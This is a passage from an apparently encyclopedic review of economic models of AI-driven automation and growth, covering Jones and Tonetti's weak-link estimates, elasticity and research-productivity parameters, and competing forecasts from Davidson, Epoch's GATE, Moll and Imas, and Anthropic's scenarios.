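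The estimates changed as the work progressed. In January, Jones and Tonetti used a baseline σ of 0.5 and found that machines improved at least 5 points faster and that freezing automation would have removed essentially all TFP growth. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of their February presentation, put automation's share of past growth at "around half". The 87% comes from the March draft, which still warned that the numbers might change. Jones and Tonetti published a later version with the NBER in November. It seems safe to say that automation mattered a great deal, but 87% is much more precise than the method can support.

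### Estimates of σ

The accounting assumes that σ is below 1, so it cannot show that weak links exist. For evidence that they do, Jones and Tonetti rely on the computing data and on a large literature about capital and labour. They cite an average elasticity of 0.3 from a meta-analysis by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues, estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 by Young, and estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval.

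These studies measure substitution between capital and labour, not between tasks. When wages rise, firms can buy less of the tasks that people do, and they can also automate some of those tasks. The elasticity between capital and labour includes both responses, but σ, the elasticity between tasks, includes only the first. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the published estimates as upper limits on σ and choose 0.3.

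Even small differences within this range matter a great deal once machines do most tasks. The table uses the chapter's formula to calculate the ceiling on output as a multiple of what workers could produce alone.

| σ | Where the value comes from | Ceiling with 50% of tasks automated | Ceiling with 90% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lowest value that Jones and Tonetti try | 2.2 | 13 |
| 0.3 | Gechert's average and the March baseline | 2.7 | 27 |
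| 0.5 | Top of Young's range, bottom of Oberfield and Raval's | 4 | 100 |
| 0.7 | Top of Oberfield and Raval's range | 10 | 2,150 |

None of these numbers describes AI research, where what matters is how easily computing power can replace researchers. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this in 2025 with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, computing power and researchers replace each other easily. When they account for frontier experiments needing more computing power as models grow, the two become complements, and a shortage of chips would hold back research even with an unlimited supply of AI researchers. With four companies and a decade of data, they could not tell which model was right, so forecasters can cite the study for or against an explosion within AI research.

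### How fast ideas get harder to find

The evidence that φ is below 1 is much better. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb collected much of it in a 2020 paper. They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, and that research productivity across the American economy had fallen by about 5% a year since the 1930s.

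This implies a value for φ, because in the idea production function each 1% improvement in technology lowers research productivity by (1 − φ)%. Over the same period, TFP grew by somewhat less than 2% a year, so research productivity fell by about 3% for every 1% rise in TFP. That makes 1 − φ about 3 and φ about −2. Each doubling of technology then multiplies the research needed for a further 1% improvement by eight. In the chapter's models, when φ is this low, automating research alone can't cause a growth explosion while people still make the goods.

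The estimate of φ depends on what counts as technology. Chip density grew by about 35% a year while the productivity of chip research fell by about 7% a year, which gives a φ of 0.8. The economy-wide estimate of −2 is therefore the wrong value for a model of chips or AI software. The calculation also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful research. If they partly duplicate each other's work, that duplication explains some of the apparent decline in research productivity, and the economy-wide φ is closer to zero than −2.

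### Machines that can do whole jobs

All of these estimates come from economies in which machines took over parts of jobs and people did the rest. Charles Jones gives the example of radiologists, who do more than read scans and whose numbers and pay have risen despite predictions that AI would replace them. He expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a self-driving car does the entire job. Once such a car is cheaper than a driver, a taxi firm has little reason to employ drivers. The firm's elasticity of substitution between capital and labour then becomes very large, whatever it was before.

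σ need not change. Cheap taxi rides still do not make up for a shortage of houses, even if robots drive the taxis and build the houses. What changes is whether the scarce tasks need people. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post that criticises Jones and Tonetti, predicts that most of the remaining weak links will not involve human labour. If so, a low σ could still slow growth, but a fixed number of workers would no longer set the ceiling, and machines might be able to produce more of whatever was scarce.

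The published elasticities reflect fairly modest changes in wages and prices, but the model's ceilings depend on the same σ applying when some tasks become a million times cheaper. A price gap that large would give people strong reasons to redesign production around the scarce task, as recording did for music by letting one performance reach millions of listeners. Such changes would make σ higher over long periods than the estimates, though nobody has measured by how much.

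The historical pace of automation may be the least reliable guide. In the chapter's worked example, undoing the weak-link result requires automating about 8% of the remaining tasks a year when σ is 0.5, and about 11% when σ is 0.3. The computer industry, the fastest sector in Jones and Tonetti's data, averaged 4.2%.

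## Growth projections and how both sides of the debate use the chapter

Forecasters who expect explosive growth and those who doubt it mostly accept the chapter's model, but they disagree about how many tasks machines will take over and how soon. Those who think machines will eventually do everything cite the chapter's conditions for explosive growth, while those who expect some essential tasks to still need people cite its cap on output.

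### The case for explosive growth

Tom Davidson made the case at length in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Davidson called growth explosive if world output rose by more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate, and asked whether AI could cause this by 2100. For most of history, higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. That loop weakened once families began to have fewer children as they grew richer. AI could restore it, because a richer economy can build more machines to do research.

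Davidson drew on models like the chapter's, in which growth can explode once machines replace people in both production and research. He answered the bottleneck argument by saying that with sufficiently advanced AI and robots, no essential task would still need a person.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the debate in 2023 and relied on the same result. Investment can multiply AI workers much faster than families can raise human ones. They also argued that automating many tasks quickly could by itself cause a burst of growth. They examined nine objections, including production bottlenecks, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it was unwarranted.

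Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, answers Baumol's objection much as Davidson does. Cost disease occurs only if there are activities that machines cannot improve, and Shulman expects AI and robots eventually to do every task. This reply is correct within the chapter's model, but it leaves open how long the last tasks will take to automate, and a forecast for any particular decade depends on that.

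GATE, a model that the research organisation Epoch AI released in 2025, supports the stronger claim that growth can surge long before machines do everything. Tasks in GATE are complements, as they are in the chapter, and ρ is −0.65, which makes σ about 0.6. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it has automated somewhere between 50% and 70%. They conclude that Baumol effects are overrated.

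Such a surge is compatible with the chapter's cap on output. With σ at 0.6, automating 30% of tasks raises the cap to about two and a half times what people could produce alone. An economy growing at 20% a year would get from that level to the cap in five years. After that, it could keep growing that fast only if machines kept taking over more tasks.

GATE's forecasts are hard to believe. With its default settings, the model predicted growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves considered extremely unlikely. It also implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate project amounted to $500 billion.

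To make GATE less extreme, Epoch added three obstacles. AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and displaced workers cannot move to other tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, and became explosive around full automation. Even together, the first two obstacles only reduced AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. Since investment drives growth in GATE, overstating investment this much probably leads the model to overstate growth too.

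Potlogea and Ho point out that GATE also omits things that would speed up growth, such as improvements in total factor productivity, and some that would slow it, such as the difficulty of building robots. They recommend optimism with only moderate confidence, and say they find it as hard to understand economists who are sure that growth cannot explode as people who are sure that it will.

### What free cognitive work would add

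Jones and Tonetti reach a much more cautious view using the formula they applied to computing, which depends on σ and on a set of tasks' share of income. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. They calculate that if AI did all of that work with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by about 2% at σ = 0.5, and by less at σ = 0.3.

They then suppose that AI does half of all paid work, roughly everything a remote worker could do at a computer. That work accounts for a third of GDP. Making it unlimited and free would raise GDP by less than 20% at σ = 0.3 and by 50% at σ = 0.5.

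These gains seem small for unlimited intelligence, partly because the calculation holds all other inputs fixed. It assumes that the half of the workforce that loses its work then does nothing. The table shows the same model's results if those people move to the remaining human tasks, and if investment also makes the capital stock grow in line with output.

| What adjusts after cognitive work becomes free | Gain in GDP at σ = 0.3 | Gain in GDP at σ = 0.5 |
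|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | 50% |
| Displaced workers move to other tasks | 48% | 100% |
| Workers move and capital grows with output | 169% | 300% |

The lower rows are optimistic, because they assume that former office workers become as productive as the nurses and electricians they join, and because the extra capital would take years to build. But the top row is too pessimistic for anything longer than a sudden shock, since people who lose their jobs eventually look for others.

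The chapter's cap on output is much higher because it includes this movement of workers. Suppose people start out doing every task and machines become infinitely good at 95% of them. At σ = 0.5, output rises 20-fold if the displaced workers stay idle. It rises 400-fold if they all move to the last 5% of tasks, since each of those tasks then gets 20 times as much labour. At σ = 0.3, the gains are about 3.6-fold and 72-fold. Anyone who quotes a figure for the effect of weak links should therefore specify what happens to the displaced workers.

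### Simulations of further automation

To study timing, Jones and Tonetti built a model in which automation and research speed each other up. Part of output pays for research, which improves machines quickly and people slowly. Better machines take over more tasks and raise output, and the extra output pays for more research.

In the March 2026 draft, σ is 0.3 and φ is −2. If automation continues as it has in American private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth.

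Jones and Tonetti run this simulation under three assumptions about the distant future. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at their work. In the third case, the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The three paths are almost identical for the first 75 years. So even if Davidson and Shulman are right that machines will one day do every task, the economy of 2075 could look much as it would if they were wrong.

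In the third case, the long-run outcome is very sensitive to σ. Growth explodes if the strength of the feedback, Φ (a capital phi, unrelated to φ), is greater than 1. Jones and Tonetti show that it is approximately

Φ = (h + x/(1 − σ)) / g,

where h is the rate at which people improve at their tasks, x is the fraction of the remaining tasks that firms automate each year, and g is the initial growth rate of total output. With h at 0.5%, x at 1.7% and g at 3%, Φ is just below 1 when σ is 0.3. Growth then very slowly approaches 19% a year and stays there. When σ is 0.5, Φ is 1.3 and growth explodes.

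Projections for the next few decades are much less sensitive to σ. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.5 and found feedback strong enough for a growth explosion, but they projected income in 2060 to be only 19% above its trend, compared with 13% in March. Disagreement about σ within this range therefore cannot explain why some people expect rapid growth by 2040 and others do not.

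In a second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, outpacing people by 9.5 percentage points a year instead of 3.6. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual American rate, so an economy that began this acceleration today would reach that point later. The numbers have also kept changing. Another draft from 2026 lowered σ to 0.2, and growth in its fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040.

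### Whether past automation is a guide to AI

Neither simulation is likely to persuade someone who thinks AI differs from earlier machines. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey points out that economists would have recognised all the model's building blocks ten years ago. Coey considers the model a very reasonable way to measure past automation, but doubts it will make AI optimists reconsider.

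In the model, one general stock of ideas improves machines at every task. But Coey expects companies to direct research at the bottlenecks, because they can profit from removing them. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, so better AI has to raise output across the economy before it can fund more research. Tadepalli's model of AI research has such a loop, and progress in it can explode while people still do some of the tasks.

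Another suggestion is to add digital workers, whose numbers grow through investment. But capital in the model already does automated tasks without human help and already grows through investment. Digital workers would therefore speed up growth only if they could do tasks that machines would otherwise not have reached, which amounts to faster automation. Research aimed at bottlenecks is a better objection, because it gives a reason why the last tasks might be automated sooner than past rates imply. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model with them.

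The blogger who predicted that most remaining weak links will not involve human labour expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti think that for several decades people will probably still do work such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. The blogger expects that by about 2030 general-purpose robots will match a typical worker and machines will outperform people at any such task that growth requires.

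Even if that happened, 30% growth would require more than full automation. An economy that invests 21% of its output and loses 5% of its capital each year can grow at 30% only if each machine produces about 1.7 times its cost every year. In the earlier example of a fully automated economy, machines initially produced a third of their cost each year. Investing more would lower the output required of each machine, but robots that only matched people would not be enough unless they were very cheap to build.

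Coey has also argued that GDP growth is a poor measure of how much AI transforms an economy. Statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending. If software becomes almost free, its share of spending approaches zero, and further improvements add little to the total. GDP growth could then stall even in an economy with an abundance of everything that thinking can produce.

This is a good reason not to equate slow growth with little change, but it does less to justify ignoring GDP. If statisticians measure prices correctly and getting richer doesn't change how people divide their spending, recorded growth adds up to the gain in living standards. The more serious problem is that statisticians often miss the value of new and better products, and AI could produce many of them.

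### Growth over the next fifteen years

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) expect AI's capabilities to grow explosively but doubt that GDP will. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, they call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They are replying to predictions like that of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could raise growth to 10 or 15% a year.

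Moll and Imas advise people to think first about how much richer they expect to be. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows at 4.7% a year, while growth of 16.6% would make it ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. They accept that a textbook model can easily produce an explosion, but argue that this requires five assumptions to hold together:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
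- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
- There are buyers for the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI does not enable cyberattacks that destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively.

The chapter's argument about weak links bears on the second assumption, because as automated goods become cheap, people might spend the savings on land or on services they want from another person. The fifth assumption is not strictly necessary, because in the chapter output can grow very quickly when machines do all the work of production, even if technology advances at its usual pace. The assumptions depend on one another, since AI that could automate the whole economy could probably automate research too.

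In the earlier table's most generous case, free cognitive work quadruples output at σ = 0.5. Spread over 15 years and added to ordinary growth of 2%, that gain amounts to growth of about 12% a year, compared with about 9% at σ = 0.3. Without capable robots or much faster research, therefore, average growth above 10% would require nearly all conditions to be favorable, which supports Moll and Imas. A single year above 10% would require much less. The two have bet that growth in American GDP per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033, so they could win even if growth passed 10% and reached 14%.

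*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a technical report for the AI company Anthropic, shows how the economy could grow very fast for one year. It uses a task model with σ at 0.5 and compares three scenarios for the American economy in 2030. Without AI, growth would be 2% a year.

| Scenario | Share of all tasks affected by AI | Productivity gain on those tasks | GDP growth in 2030 | GDP compared with no AI |
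|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 35% | 2.4% | +1.6% |
| Substantial | 12% | 57% | 5.4% | +8.3% |
| Extreme | 30% | 120% | 15.4% | +32.4% |

In the extreme scenario, AI affects about half of cognitive work and slightly more than doubles productivity there. The GDP gain is still about two-thirds of what Jones and Tonetti's formula gives, at the same σ, for infinite productivity in all cognitive work. The gain is this large mainly because many displaced workers find other jobs and the capital stock becomes 56% larger than it would be without AI. The GDP gain falls to 21% if capital responds less readily to higher returns, and rises to 43% if investors supply as much capital as firms want at the usual return.

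The 15.4% is the growth rate for a single year in which AI spreads very quickly, and the model does not imply that this rate would last. The model has no robots, which is largely why it stops at 2030. Research speeds up only slightly, because physical tasks limit its pace. The model also leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, and Korinek and colleagues say that it cannot produce the chapter's singularities.

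Anthropic attaches no probabilities to its scenarios, so the extreme one is not evidence that double-digit growth is likely. Moll and Imas cite Anthropic's model in support of their own position, noting that even it reaches double-digit growth only in the extreme scenario. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some economists who reviewed the work considered that scenario more of a thought experiment, while more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could accelerate technological progress.

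Charles Jones, who worked on both the chapter and these scenarios, now works for Anthropic. *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones 2026), the Chinese translation of the journal version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, disclosed that he would be on leave from Stanford and the NBER from 30 June 2026 as a paid employee of the company. Anthropic first approached him about a job when the essay was in proofs. The connection is relevant because Anthropic sells AI and has an interest in how people see AI's economic effects, although the January and March drafts with Tonetti predate the leave.

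In the essay, Jones describes two extremes for the next 25 to 30 years, one in which AI greatly accelerates growth and one in which it continues business as usual. He expects something in between, and thinks growth could eventually exceed 5% a year if AI automates nearly all the weak links. The gains would take decades to arrive, but the dangers might come sooner. When every link is essential, damage to one can do great harm. Jones's example is someone using an AI with superhuman programming skills to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. The AI would have to be extremely good at only one task to make such an attack possible, while explosive growth requires machines to be good at almost all tasks.
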